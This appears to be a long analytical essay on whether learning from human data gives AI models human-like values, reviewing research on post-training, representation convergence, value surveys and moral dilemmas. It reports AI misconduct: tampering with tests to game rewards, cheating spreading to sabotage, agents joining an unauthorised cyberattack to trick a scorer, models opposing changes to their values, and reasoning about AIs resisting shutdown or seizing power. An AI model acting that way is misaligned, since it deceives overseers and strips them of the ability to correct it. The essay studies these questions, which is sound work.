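Their results include an exception, five versions of OLMo-3 7B that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning without any example answers in between. For these versions, *I* at the base model was between 0.33 and 0.94. So reinforcement learning by itself left much more of the original pattern in place than the routes with example answers did.

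### Selecting dispositions or building new ones

A defender of the argument from human data can accept all these findings and still say that later training only selects among dispositions the model learned from people. The persona selection model is one version of this reply. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* doubts the idea as a safety plan but gives a good example in favour of it. Training a model on archaic names for birds can make it answer questions in Victorian prose. The bird names can't have taught it to write like a Victorian, so the model must have learned that earlier.

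The superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023, holds that a model learns what it knows in pretraining and that later stages mainly teach it a format and a style. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested this on six base models and their post-trained versions by asking them whether a person or an AI had written various German texts. Simple classifiers could usually find the answer in the models' internal activations, but the models' own answers didn't use this information and were often reversed. Post-training made those answers somewhat worse on average, but it corrected answers that several base models had got wrong on another task, judging whether statements containing "not" were true.

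Laubrock then added 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to the fine-tuning data. The models' answers about newspaper articles and textbook summaries improved, and their answers about chat messages reversed. The information in their activations for the texts changed little, so this small amount of training had changed how the models used information they already had.

If values work the same way, selection is less reassuring than it sounds, because a model could keep a fully human concept of cruelty while later training determines whether cruelty counts for or against an action.

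The line between selecting and building is also blurred, as the mathematics of reward training shows. Suppose training maximises the average reward minus β times a penalty for moving away from the starting model π₀ (the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which PPO commonly uses). The best possible result is then

π(*y* | *x*) ∝ π₀(*y* | *x*) · e^(*r*(*y*)/β)

where *r*(*y*) is the reward for the answer *y*. Take a programming task so hard that honest attempts always fail and score 0, while tampering with the tests scores 1. If the starting model tampers 1% of the time, training multiplies the odds of tampering by e^(1/β). The trained model will tamper 2.7% of the time if β is 1, 60% if β is 0.2, and 99.6% if β is 0.1.

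The starting probabilities remain in the formula, and anything that starts with a probability of zero can never appear, which supports the selection reading. But ten rounds of training with β at 1, each starting from the result of the last, have the same effect as one round with β at 0.1. With enough rounds, selection can produce dispositions that nobody in the corpus had, much as dog breeders produced dachshunds from wolves by choosing among the puppies they had in each generation.

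Cheating on scores is a good place to look for such a disposition, and Evans names it as a possible exception to his view that models act mainly through personas. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model learned to cheat when trained on coding tasks whose scoring it could game. It also began to misbehave in ways unrelated to scores, including sabotage and cooperation with malicious people. Safety training on ordinary chats restored good behaviour in chats but not in agent tasks.

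The same researchers found that the wider misbehaviour mostly disappeared if they told the model during training that the cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated and still earned the same reward for it, so the reward alone can't explain why the misbehaviour had spread. The spread seems to have depended on what cheating implies about the cheater, which the model presumably learned from human text. This favours the selection reading for the wider misbehaviour, but it doesn't show whether the habit of cheating itself was modelled on human behaviour.

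In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents joined an unauthorised attack on the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, which found that the agents' most common reason for joining was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. People try to game their assessments too, but usually to get something else, such as a degree or a bonus, and it isn't clear that the agents wanted anything beyond the score. The finding also doesn't show that reinforcement learning caused the behaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced it.

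### Whether more reinforcement learning would make models less human

Byrnes expects AI to become less humanlike as it becomes more powerful. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026; ASI means artificial superintelligence), he argues that an AI can accomplish impressive things in only two ways. It can imitate skilled people, or it can search for actions that achieve a goal, which he calls consequentialism. Imitation copies people's restraint along with their skill, but a search finds whatever works, so an AI given a rule against lying tends to learn only to avoid getting caught.

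Byrnes doesn't claim that present models are ruthless. He thinks their abilities come almost entirely from imitation, and a 2026 *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* includes among its topics post-training on scored tasks as a "thin layer" of consequentialism. But he thinks imitation can't take an AI far beyond what people already know, so to get there, developers will have to make language models much more consequentialist or build a different kind of AI that is. He expects ruthlessness in both cases unless somebody first finds a way to prevent it.

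In the comments, Byrnes asks readers to imagine millions of language models in a sealed box with a simulated world. After the equivalent of thousands of years, we open the box and hope to find that the models have invented new sciences, as people have since 30,000 BC. This requires some way of selecting which new ideas to keep. Byrnes thinks the selection must ultimately depend on results, because otherwise errors would pile up. As the models keep learning from the ideas that survive, human text becomes a shrinking part of what shaped them.

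One commenter objected that reinforcement learning already makes up a growing share of training, so Byrnes should be less sure that abilities come from imitation. The commenter also pointed out that humans would pass the box test by pursuing results, yet their social instincts would keep most of them from becoming ruthless. A language model might have acquired a similar restraint by imitating people.

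More optimistic readers of the essay build on this idea. They think developers can give a model the character of a decent scientist or entrepreneur, who pursues ambitious goals but won't do anything very dangerous, and can then maintain that character with further training. One put the chance of this working at over 50%. Another argued that people choose projects that fit their values and often notice when success at a project starts to conflict with those values, which limits how far the project can change them. Byrnes replied that learning without human input needs some measure of success to guide it. He expects enough training on any such measure to wear away the niceness that came from pretraining.

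Under the formula for reward training, two actions that earn the same reward keep the proportions they had in the starting model, so kindness can survive any amount of training if it doesn't lower the reward. If it does, it becomes rarer unless the scorer also rewards kindness. The optimists therefore need tasks in which kindness seldom lowers the reward, or scorers that can recognise it. Byrnes thinks that a powerful enough search will nearly always find a way to score higher without it.

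The formula simplifies real training by treating each action separately. In Anthropic's experiment, lessons from one kind of task spread to others. This could weaken the optimists' case, because a model that learns to cheat on coding tasks could become less honest elsewhere. It could also strengthen their case, because honesty learned in other training could carry over to coding.

In the comparison of Gemini models, reinforcement learning had changed behaviour on safety tests very little. That could be because human-like character is robust, or because the layer of consequentialism is still thin, so the result fits both views. Google DeepMind warns that the result may not hold for other companies' models or for later versions of Gemini.

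## Whether similar environments are enough for similar values

Even if a model learned from much the same environment as a person, its values would resemble a person's only if learners with similar environments end up with similar values, which is the third premise of the argument from human data. Critics of the argument sometimes rely on the converse, that learners with different environments must end up with different values. Both claims could be false. Sisters who grew up together can disagree about almost everything, and strangers from distant countries can agree that a guest should eat first.

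### The space of possible minds

Yudkowsky pictures the space of possible minds as a giant sphere, with all of humanity in one tiny part of it. He compares people to cars of the same make and model painted slightly different colours. On this view, an AI could come from anywhere in the sphere and would probably be very unlike us.

Pope thinks the picture is misleading, because real data with many dimensions rarely fill the space available to them. For example, a million pixels could form any pattern, but nearly every random pattern looks like static, and actual photographs occupy a tiny part of the space. Pope expects the same of minds, because only certain designs work.

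Pope thinks the variety of minds people could build soon is limited because few learning processes work and few data sets are available to train them on. He lists eleven ambitious methods that researchers have tried, such as networks that edit their own weights and architectures found by simulated evolution, and says that most don't work very well. He adds that engineers arrived at the brain's mix of prediction and reinforcement learning, although few were trying to copy it. Nearly everyone also starts from human text, and Pope thinks data matters more than the learning process.

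Pope's claim is only about the near future, so it matters little that a few decades of failed alternatives are weak evidence about what might work eventually. A more serious problem is that a shortage of data sets mainly explains why AI systems would resemble each other. The systems would resemble people only if learning from people's writing is enough like learning from people's experiences.

Pope cited two experiments as evidence that training leaves little room for variation. Moschella and colleagues joined the first part of one trained network to the last part of another, and the combination worked without further training. They described each item by its similarity to a fixed set of reference items, much as one can locate a town by its distances from London, Paris and Rome whichever way the map is turned. In the other experiment, researchers trained an image classifier with nearly 30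 million parameters by adjusting only 40 numbers.

The second result supports Pope less than it seems to. The researchers found their 40 directions by first training the network in the ordinary way and recording how its weights moved, so the result covers one kind of training run rather than the whole range of minds that training could produce. Things that vary along only a few dimensions can also be very different, just as two numbers are enough to specify places as far apart as London and Sydney.

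*The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (2025) provides broader evidence of this kind. It reports that networks with the same architecture often have weights in the same low-dimensional region, even when trained on unrelated data. The evidence includes about 500 vision transformers and 50 Llama 3 8B models. But each architecture has its own region. If unrelated data sets lead to the same region, architecture must explain that similarity, which counts against Pope's view that data matters more. Data could still determine where in the region a model ends up.

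### What separately trained models have in common

Most research on this question now compares representations, the lists of numbers that models compute for each input. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that as models become more capable, their representations converge on one shared statistical model of reality, whatever kind of data they learned from. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

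They tested this on 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. Vision models processed the pictures and language models the captions. For each of the *n* items *i*, Huh and colleagues found its *k* nearest neighbours in model A, written *A*(*i*), and in model B, written *B*(*i*), and averaged the overlap:

*S* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ |*A*(*i*) ∩ *B*(*i*)| / *k*

With *k* = 10, a violin scores 0.3 if its picture and caption share three neighbours. The more capable language models agreed more with the vision models.

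Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some of the evidence for convergence came from the size of the models. Many similarity measures give wider models higher scores even when their representations are unrelated. Deeper models have more layers to compare, so a researcher who reports the best match between any two layers is more likely to find a high one. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled pairs produced. The correlation between similarity and language ability then fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one common measure of overall similarity, but stayed near 0.85 on a measure of shared neighbours. They concluded that models converge on which things are close to each other, but not on an overall arrangement or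 on the distances.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that shared neighbours are only part of what converges. The researchers connected all the items in each model with the shortest possible network of links, then compared which links the models shared. After the same correction, more capable models also generally shared more links. The trend was weaker when the links also had to match in length.

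*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) found a narrower kind of agreement, mainly between models that use the same kind of data. In a collection of only 1,024 items, two models may share a nearest neighbour because nothing closer is available. When the collection was enlarged to 15 million items, the overlap between a vision model's ten nearest neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008. For a picture of a car, the vision model's nearest neighbour might now be another car in the same pose, while the language model's might be a caption about the same make. Pairs of models that used the same kind of data still had overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62. On a set of labelled pictures, six language models ordered the captions within a category almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98.

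Researchers still disagree about what converges, and *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) describes four studies as offering competing hypotheses. But the results fit the third premise fairly well if it is about concepts, because language models learn from similar text and organise it similarly. The results are also evidence against a strict form of the converse, since models trained on pictures share broad categories with models trained on text. A child and a language model might likewise distinguish honesty from deceit but disagree about which lies are harmless.

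*Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a learner's representations depend on what it has to do with its data as well as on the data. The researchers trained pairs of small models and varied how much of their data and their tasks they shared. In nearly all the tests, more overlap of either kind went with more similar representations, and combining the two had the strongest effect. To separate the effect of the task from that of the data, they also trained models on identical images of coloured shapes and digits, but with different labels, so one model might learn to name the shape while the other named the digit. One flaw in this design is that the models with identical tasks had to distinguish 800 classes and those with the most different tasks only 8 or 10, so finer labels could explain some of the similarity.

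### The gap between concepts and motives

Two models can understand a situation the same way and respond differently. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 16 language models on 800 reasoning problems. They divided each model's layers at the point where a simple classifier could first predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. The models' average similarity was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it.

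Networks with random weights scored 0.864 when compared with each other, which makes the first figure less impressive. The models' different vocabularies might explain some of the later difference. The experiment was about reasoning, and a model that solves a problem in an unusual way may still have the same values as the others.

The logical gap between concepts and motives is easier to see in a simple formula. Suppose an agent describes each action *x* by features φ(*x*), such as how much pain it causes and whether it breaks a promise. The agent then values the action at

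*V*(*x*) = *w* · φ(*x*)

where *w* gives the weight of each feature. Two agents can have identical features and opposite weights. For example, a nurse and a poisoner both need to know which dose is lethal. All the similarity measures above compare φ, so they would give these two a perfect score.

Shared concepts make values easier to teach. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023), simple learning agents chose repeatedly from sets of ten actions and received feedback based on human moral ratings. Each agent used a different language model's judgments of which actions were similar. Agents learned faster and chose fewer immoral actions while learning when these judgments were closer to people's. The result held for ten aspects of values, including honesty and fairness.

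Wynn and colleagues call human-like representations helpful but not sufficient, and their mathematics shows why. The agent's predicted ratings for new actions are

*ŷ* = *K*\*ᵀ *K*⁻¹ *y*

where *y* contains the ratings it has received, *K* the similarities among the actions it has tried, and *K*\* their similarities to the new ones. Suppose an agent has tried only stealing sweets, with a rating of −2, and gives stealing a bicycle a similarity of 0.8 to it. On a scale where an action's similarity to itself is 1, it predicts −1.6 for the bicycle. If its teacher had praised the theft with +2, it would predict +1.6. Reversing all the ratings reverses all the predictions, so human-like concepts make it just as easy to teach the opposite of human values.

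Human text contains the ratings too, since people praise kindness far more often than cruelty, and a defender of the argument from human data could point to this. But a model also has to use those ratings in its own choices, and it can predict them correctly without doing so.

### The octopus civilisation

In *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, Viteri argues that a learner's concepts constrain its values. He says values are built out of concepts, because an AI can't want paperclips without a concept of a paperclip. Many people would reply that training might still lead an AI to value any of its concepts. Viteri doubts that the outcome would be so arbitrary. Learners form similar concepts because those concepts are useful, and he thinks usefulness should also determine which ones they value.

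Viteri tries to make this plausible with the example of octopuses who invent the transformer and turn out to have reasonably human values. Before they could train a model, they would need chip factories, global supply lines, and some way to agree on prices. All of this requires huge numbers of octopuses to cooperate, which gets harder as the group grows. If a project fails whenever anyone cheats, and each member is honest 99% of the time, a group of 10 succeeds about 90% of the time and a group of 1,000 almost never does. Viteri sees a close resemblance between learning to cooperate in larger groups and coming to care about a wider circle of others.

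He admits he has not shown that large-scale cooperation leads to human values, since a civilisation devoted to paperclips might coordinate very well. He left that argument for a later essay. The selection also needs competition, because a badly organised civilisation without rivals could survive indefinitely.

The argument from similar environments to similar values is missing a large step. Soares's point that a mind can cooperate out of calculation rather than kindness applies to octopuses too. Cooperation within a group also doesn't determine how the group treats outsiders. People cooperated to invent the transformer, for example, but they also eat octopuses. Members of an AI civilisation could be scrupulously fair to each other and still treat people much as people treat octopuses.

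### How much people's values differ

Comparing human societies partly tests both the third premise and its converse, because children around the world are raised very differently. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed a survey in which people rate how important various values are as guiding principles in their lives. In 2001, Schwartz and Anat Bardi compared samples of the general population in 13 nations, schoolteachers in 56 and students in 54. Benevolence, independence of thought, and concern for all people and for nature consistently ranked highest, while power, tradition and excitement ranked lowest. In 83% of the samples, the ranking correlated with the worldwide ranking at 0.80 or higher.

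Ronald Fischer and Schwartz examined data from dozens of countries in 2011 and again found more agreement than disagreement between them, though people within a country still differed a good deal. If country accounted for 10% of the variance in a value, for example, the other 90% would remain among people who share a national culture. The average squared difference between two people from different countries would then be only 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 times that between two people from the same country.

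These surveys ask about very general values, and people can agree that kindness is important without agreeing on what it requires. In a 2019 Pew survey, 94% of people in Sweden said society should accept homosexuality, compared with 7% in Nigeria. Like the vision and language models, people can agree on broad categories and still differ greatly in the details.

Behaviour varies too. Joseph Henrich and colleagues had people in 15 small-scale societies play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. The average offer ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of Peru, who seldom work with anyone outside their families, to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia, who depend on large crews and share each catch. Offers tended to be higher where people traded more and gained more from cooperating, which gives Viteri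 some support. But even the Machiguenga offered much more than a purely selfish player would if he expected the other player to accept any amount.

Different environments don't have to produce entirely different values, at least in people. One plausible reason is that people have the same innate drives. A child in Lagos and a child in Stockholm both dislike pain and enjoy company, so different experiences can teach them similar things. Schwartz and Bardi also suggest that every society needs its members to cooperate, work, and satisfy their own desires in acceptable ways, and so teaches them to rank values in a way that serves those needs.

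If the agreement depends on shared drives, it gives no reason to expect a language model to have the same values. If societies teach those values, a model might learn them from the societies' writing. The surveys can't separate these explanations, because every population surveyed had both the drives and the teaching.

### What the typing monkeys leave out

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that human data makes human values more likely in an AI, but their comparison with monkeys at typewriters implies that the odds remain tiny. "To be or not to be" has 18 characters, counting spaces. A monkey typing at random on 27 keys would produce it on a given attempt with a probability of 27⁻¹⁸, or about 1 in 6 × 10²⁵. A typist who had learned enough English to get each character right 90% of the time, given the ones before, would produce it with a probability of 0.9¹⁸, or about 15%. The target is equally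 narrow in both cases, so its narrowness alone doesn't determine the odds.

Nobody has done a similar calculation for values. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that a tangle of machinery drives current models, and point to chatbots that seem to try to keep psychotic users psychotic. They expect a more advanced AI to pursue whatever results from the balance of many internal forces. They think some of its drives might be loosely related to human concepts, but that most ways of giving an AI something people care about would still end badly.

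The chatbots' behaviour is good evidence that training can produce habits nobody wanted, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Carlsmith complains that people worried about alignment tend to count strange behaviour in new situations as evidence that alignment is hard, without counting good behaviour in new situations as evidence that it is easy.

The many interacting forces that shape an AI's values would make it very unlikely to end up with human values if those had many parts and each had to come out right separately. With 20 independent parts and a 50% chance for each, the chance of getting them all is about one in a million. But the parts may not be independent. A model that learns to imitate a decent person might get honesty, patience and a dislike of cruelty together, in which case the probabilities can't simply be multiplied. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that these traits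 will stop occurring together once the AI is much smarter and in a very different situation. That is possible, but it is a prediction about how training generalises, and the monkeys provide no evidence for it.

### How much resemblance would be enough

The odds that similar environments are enough also depend on how closely an AI's values have to match ours. Carlsmith says an AI needs exactly the right values only if it shapes the whole future without accepting correction, because pursuing slightly wrong values to an extreme could leave almost nothing that people care about. An AI that follows instructions mainly has to refuse rogue actions such as resisting shutdown or seizing power.

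He describes four features of an AI's motives that bear on this. A simplified version of his account is that the AI goes rogue if

*pA* − (1 − *p*)*F* − *I* > *S*

Here *p* is the AI's chance of success, *A* is how much it wants the power it would gain (its ambition), *F* is how much it dislikes failing, *I* is its aversion to the steps involved (its inhibition), and *S* is how satisfied it is with the best safe option. Suppose *A* is 100, *F* is 40 and *S* is 10. If the chance of success is 50%, any *I* above 20 keeps the AI safe. If it is 99%, *I* has to exceed 88.6. An AI with peculiar goals can therefore be safe if its inhibitions are strong or its ambitions small, but fear of failure stops helping as the AI becomes more powerful.

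On this account, an AI could share most human values and still be dangerous. People resist being killed or brainwashed, and an AI that felt the same way about being switched off or retrained would lack one of the inhibitions Carlsmith wants. A rather alien AI could be safer if it didn't mind these things.

He compares such an AI to an image classifier. Changes to a picture too small for a person to notice can make a classifier mistake a cat for something else, yet classifiers are reliable enough for many practical uses. An AI's idea of going rogue might similarly differ from ours in odd cases that never arise.

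The comparison is weaker for an AI that has goals of its own, because it may look for the odd cases. An AI that refuses to copy itself to another computer but badly wants to finish a task could find a plan that gets around its idea of copying. Carlsmith acknowledges this problem and also thinks that alien motives make it harder for people to predict how an AI will treat a new case. He is more hopeful about AIs of intermediate ability, which could help with safety research. If AIs are smarter than people and have strange motives, he considers it extremely dangerous to rely on them to turn down power. If people ever have to do so, he wants them to stop as soon as they can.

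## How closely the measured values of models match those of people

If the argument from human data is right, models and people should give similar results when their values are measured. Researchers have mostly tested this by giving models questionnaires written for people, asking models to choose between outcomes, or classifying the values models express in conversations. These methods record what a model says, which is easier to measure than what it would do.

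### Which people models resemble on questionnaires

Many of these comparisons use the World Values Survey, which asks people about subjects such as religion, family and politics. According to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), the survey's latest wave covers 66 countries and regions, with more than 1,000 respondents in each.

In an early experiment described in *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent*, Johnson, Panai and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3 value-laden texts from several countries and used the survey to interpret the results. The model's output sometimes changed the values in a text to ones closer to dominant American opinion. More than 93% of GPT-3's training text was in English, the first language of about 5% of people. A year later, in *Which Humans?*, Atari and colleagues compared GPT's survey answers with those of people around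 the world. The more a country's culture differed from that of the United States, the less its people's answers resembled GPT's (correlation −0.70).

Later results are more mixed. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an evaluation in which five GPT models gave answers close to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries, whatever culture the prompt mentioned. But in *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025), the models' profiles of different countries were nearly the same, close to the middle of almost every scale and clearly different from the human data. However, asking a model to describe a country's culture tests its knowledge of the people there, and a model could describe them badly whatever its own values were.

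Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, compared 106 models with about 95,000 people from the survey. They put 150,000 queries to each model and converted the answers of both models and people into scores on the ten values in Schwartz's theory. The distance of a person or model from the average of all the people is then

*d* = √[ Σₖ (*v*ₖ − *m*ₖ)² ]

where *v*ₖ is the score on value *k* and *m*ₖ is the average human score. The table gives some of the results.

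| Person or model | Distance from the human average |
|---|---|
| Hunyuan 7B | 0.410 |
| Average person | 0.527 |
| Doubao 1.5 | 0.536 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.608 |
| GPT-5 | 0.974 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.505 |

Zhang and colleagues also sorted the people into five types. Most of the leading commercial models were closest to the rarest type, which makes up about 10.5% of respondents and scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction. The models were also close to one another. On a measure that compares whole groups, most models were further from the most similar country than any two countries were from each other. Zhang and colleagues conclude that advanced models share a narrow set of values instead of reflecting human diversity.

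Part of the evidence is that 11 of 21 representative models varied less in their answers than the people of any country did. This is weak evidence because it compares one model's repeated answers with the answers of thousands of people, and one person answering repeatedly would probably also vary less than a country. Models from rival companies also ended up close together, which is more significant. Models differ a good deal in how far they are from the human average. Claude Opus 4.6 was only 15% further from it than the average person is, while GPT-5 was 85% further.

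The conversion from survey answers may also not capture Schwartz's values very well, which would make all the distances hard to interpret. In Zhang and colleagues' human data, power is the second most prominent value worldwide, but Schwartz and Bardi found that people nearly everywhere rank it among the lowest.

Zhang and colleagues added pressure to their prompts, such as economic hardship or the demands of a social hierarchy. This changed the models' scores for power, stimulation and hedonism the most, and hardly affected benevolence or universalism, which is concern for all people and for nature. The steadiness of the models' answers about caring for others would be encouraging if it held up on a better scale.

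### How much the wording matters

A questionnaire can't measure a model's values if the answers depend on how the questions are formatted. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested this on five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had answered. Reversing the order of the options, or asking for an option's number instead of its text, often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

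If reversing a list changes a model's answers by more than typical countries differ, it means little to say that the model resembles Sweden more than Jordan. But the standard deviation between countries is fairly easy to exceed, since people within a country differ much more than countries do. Khan and colleagues also didn't give people the rearranged questions, and people's survey answers depend on layout too.

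They then told the models to answer as people from particular countries. The average distance between a model's answers and a country's was 6.14 times the average distance between two countries. Prompts that a program had optimised for the task reduced the ratio to 1.94. The answers of people in another country would therefore usually have been a better guide to what Mexicans think than those of a model told to answer as a Mexican.

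Khan and colleagues also tested the models on a simulated hiring decision. They had GPT-4o rewrite cover letters in contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist, and asked the models which applicant they preferred. When the models had to give reasons before their rating, their preferences changed significantly on three of six cultural dimensions. Telling the model that it was a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach also changed its preferences significantly on three dimensions. An employer screening applicants with such a model could therefore change who got an interview by adding "explain your reasoning" to the prompt.

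### Consistent but odd preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, took a different approach and asked whether a model's choices fit together. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They then asked 23 models to choose between pairs of these outcomes, presenting each pair in both orders. They assumed that a model assigns each outcome *x* a utility that varies a little from one occasion to the next, with mean μ(*x*) and variance σ²(*x*). The probability that it prefers *x* to *y* is then

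*P*(*x* ≻ *y*) = Φ( [μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)] / √[σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)] )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If one set of utilities predicts choices that the researchers held back, the choices are consistent with each other.

Utilities predicted the choices of more capable models better than those of less capable ones. The largest models also rarely had circular preferences, in which they preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. These appeared in fewer than 1% of the triples that Mazeika and colleagues sampled, whereas random choices would produce them in a quarter. When the largest models answered open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, they named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time, so their preferences weren't just a product of having to answer "A" or "B".

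The utilities of more capable models were also more similar to one another. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that this is because the models learned from much the same text, which would fit the third premise, that similar environments produce similar values. But similar post-training could have the same effect, and the study didn't separate the two explanations.

Consistent preferences can still be strange. Mazeika and colleagues estimated how GPT-4o trades off lives in different countries by fitting a curve for each country:

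*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

Here *N* is the number of lives saved, *a* is how strongly that number affects the model's preferences, and *b* reflects the people's country. "Utility Engineering" reports that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above a middle-class American's.

Even a weak prejudice could produce the ten-to-one figure. Suppose *a* is 0.2 for both countries, and *b* is 0.46 higher for Japan. Ten American lives are then worth as much as one Japanese life, because 0.2 × ln 10 ≈ 0.46. If each utility has a variance of 1, the model would choose one Japanese life over one American life only about 63% of the time. If *a* were 1 and the difference in *b* stayed the same, the model would still choose the Japanese life about 63% of the time, but the exchange rate would be about 1.6 to one. A large exchange rate can therefore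 mean that nationality strongly affects the model's choices or that the number of deaths affects them too little, and either would be a serious fault.

Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison of lives across 11 countries with GPT-4o, using rating scales instead of Mazeika and colleagues' curves. When the scale had no neutral option, the model again favoured some countries over others. When they added "No preference", it chose that for every pair. They attribute the unequal preferences to the way researchers had asked the question. Mazeika and colleagues had already written that the model might deny any preference if asked outright.

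Both results could be true of one model, just as a person can sincerely believe that all lives matter equally but show a slight bias when he has to choose. Which result matters more depends on what the model is for. An AI that writes essays about ethics can decline to rank nations, but one that decides which of two emergency calls gets the only ambulance has no neutral option, so a small bias would affect who gets help.

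Mazeika and colleagues' experiments had no human participants, and a language model simulated the politicians in their political comparison. We therefore don't know how odd people's preferences would look if they answered the same questions. GPT-4o preferred its own wellbeing to a stranger's, which Mazeika and colleagues call selfish, but this preference is common among people. They also found that models discount future money roughly as people do, and that more capable models are more opposed to having their values changed, as many people would be. These findings fit the argument from human data fairly well, though the last is unwelcome to anyone who wants to be able to correct an AI.

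### The same dilemmas for models and people

In *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024), four older models decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. Like people, they generally chose to save humans over pets and more lives over fewer, but their preferences tended to be more uncompromising than people's.

*Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared the responses of a representative sample of 285 Americans and four models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct) to 22 dilemmas. In nine, self-interest conflicted with the good of a group, for example over saving water in a drought, and the models chose the altruistic option more often than people did. In the other 13, which were moral dilemmas such as whether to report an employer's unethical practices,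 the models were more inclined than people to recommend doing nothing.

Unlike the people, the models also tended to prefer answering "no". If a nurse asks whether she should report a colleague, a model may answer no. If she asks instead whether she should keep quiet, it may answer no again, which now means she should report him. Cheung and colleagues confirmed this tendency in a second experiment, with 474 new participants and carefully reworded dilemmas, and again in a third, which used everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum. Rewording affected people's answers much less. Because people and models got the same questions, these results partly supply the human comparison that Khan and colleagues' work on layout lacked.

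In a final experiment, Cheung and colleagues looked for the source of these biases. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that the chat version of Llama 3.1 strongly preferred inaction and "no", but the pretrained version and Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments, did not. The difference from people therefore probably came from training the model to be a chatbot rather than from the human text, which fits the earlier evidence that post-training changes opinions. However, a pretrained model that understood the dilemmas poorly might also show no bias, because its answers would be close to random.

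Small changes in format can upset results of this kind. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling the two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' moral judgements. They think earlier conclusions about the moral judgements of language models do not hold.

In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet got dilemmas in the same words that people had seen. The models occasionally replied that an AI has no moral preferences, and the researchers then told them to pick an option. The same reply from a person would probably count as a missing answer. If a model chooses only because someone has told it to, its choice may be weak evidence of what it would do unprompted.

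Oh and Demberg's conclusion may be too sweeping, because a preference that survives many changes of wording could still be real. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over the order of the options for this reason. But a value is a lasting disposition, so it has to survive such changes, and many of the measured values don't. People aren't perfectly consistent either, but they were more consistent than the models in Cheung and colleagues' experiments.

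### What models express in conversation

In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied real conversations with Claude. They started with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025, 91% of them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and kept the 308,210 in which the answer depended more on judgment than on fact. To protect users' privacy, another Claude model read the conversations and labelled the values in them. For example, if a user complains that his job doesn't match what he was promised and Claude suggests that he try to reshape the role, the label might be "personal agency".

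This method found 3,307 different values in Claude's answers and 2,483 in what users wrote. Claude's most common values were helpfulness (in 23.4% of the conversations), professionalism (22.9%), transparency (17.4%), clarity (16.6%) and thoroughness (14.3%). The most common among users were authenticity (3.8%), efficiency (2.6%) and clarity (2.2%).

The lists have more in common than these percentages suggest, since six values appear in the top ten of both. Neither top ten includes kindness, fairness or loyalty. Many people use Claude for work, and even "authenticity" appeared most often in requests for marketing copy, fiction and career materials. A user who asked for marketing copy may only have wanted it to sound less like an advertisement.

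Claude's values were also more concentrated than users' values. Its five most common values made up nearly 24% of the times a value appeared in its answers. Users expressed an average of 1.48 values per conversation, and their five most common made up only about 8%. This is unsurprising, because one assistant was talking to many people who wanted different things.

We can't tell from the totals whether Claude has more values than its users, because the labelling model counted values that Claude's answers only implied, but counted users' values only if they stated them outright. If a man asks how to look after his sick mother, for example, his devotion to her doesn't count unless he mentions it. Because of this difference, the model found no user values in 54.9% of conversations, compared with 1.4% for Claude's values.

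Claude and its users also have different roles. A customer in a hardware shop rarely expresses professionalism or thoroughness, but he might express both all day at his own job. Huang and colleagues had no group of human advisers answering the same requests as Claude. Comparing Claude with such a group would be a better test of whether its values are human-like.

The paper also warns that a Claude model might tend to see helpfulness in another Claude model's answers. Human reviewers agreed with 98.8% of the labels they checked, so large errors are unlikely. But reviewers can confirm only that an answer expresses honesty, not that the model would be honest if lying worked better.

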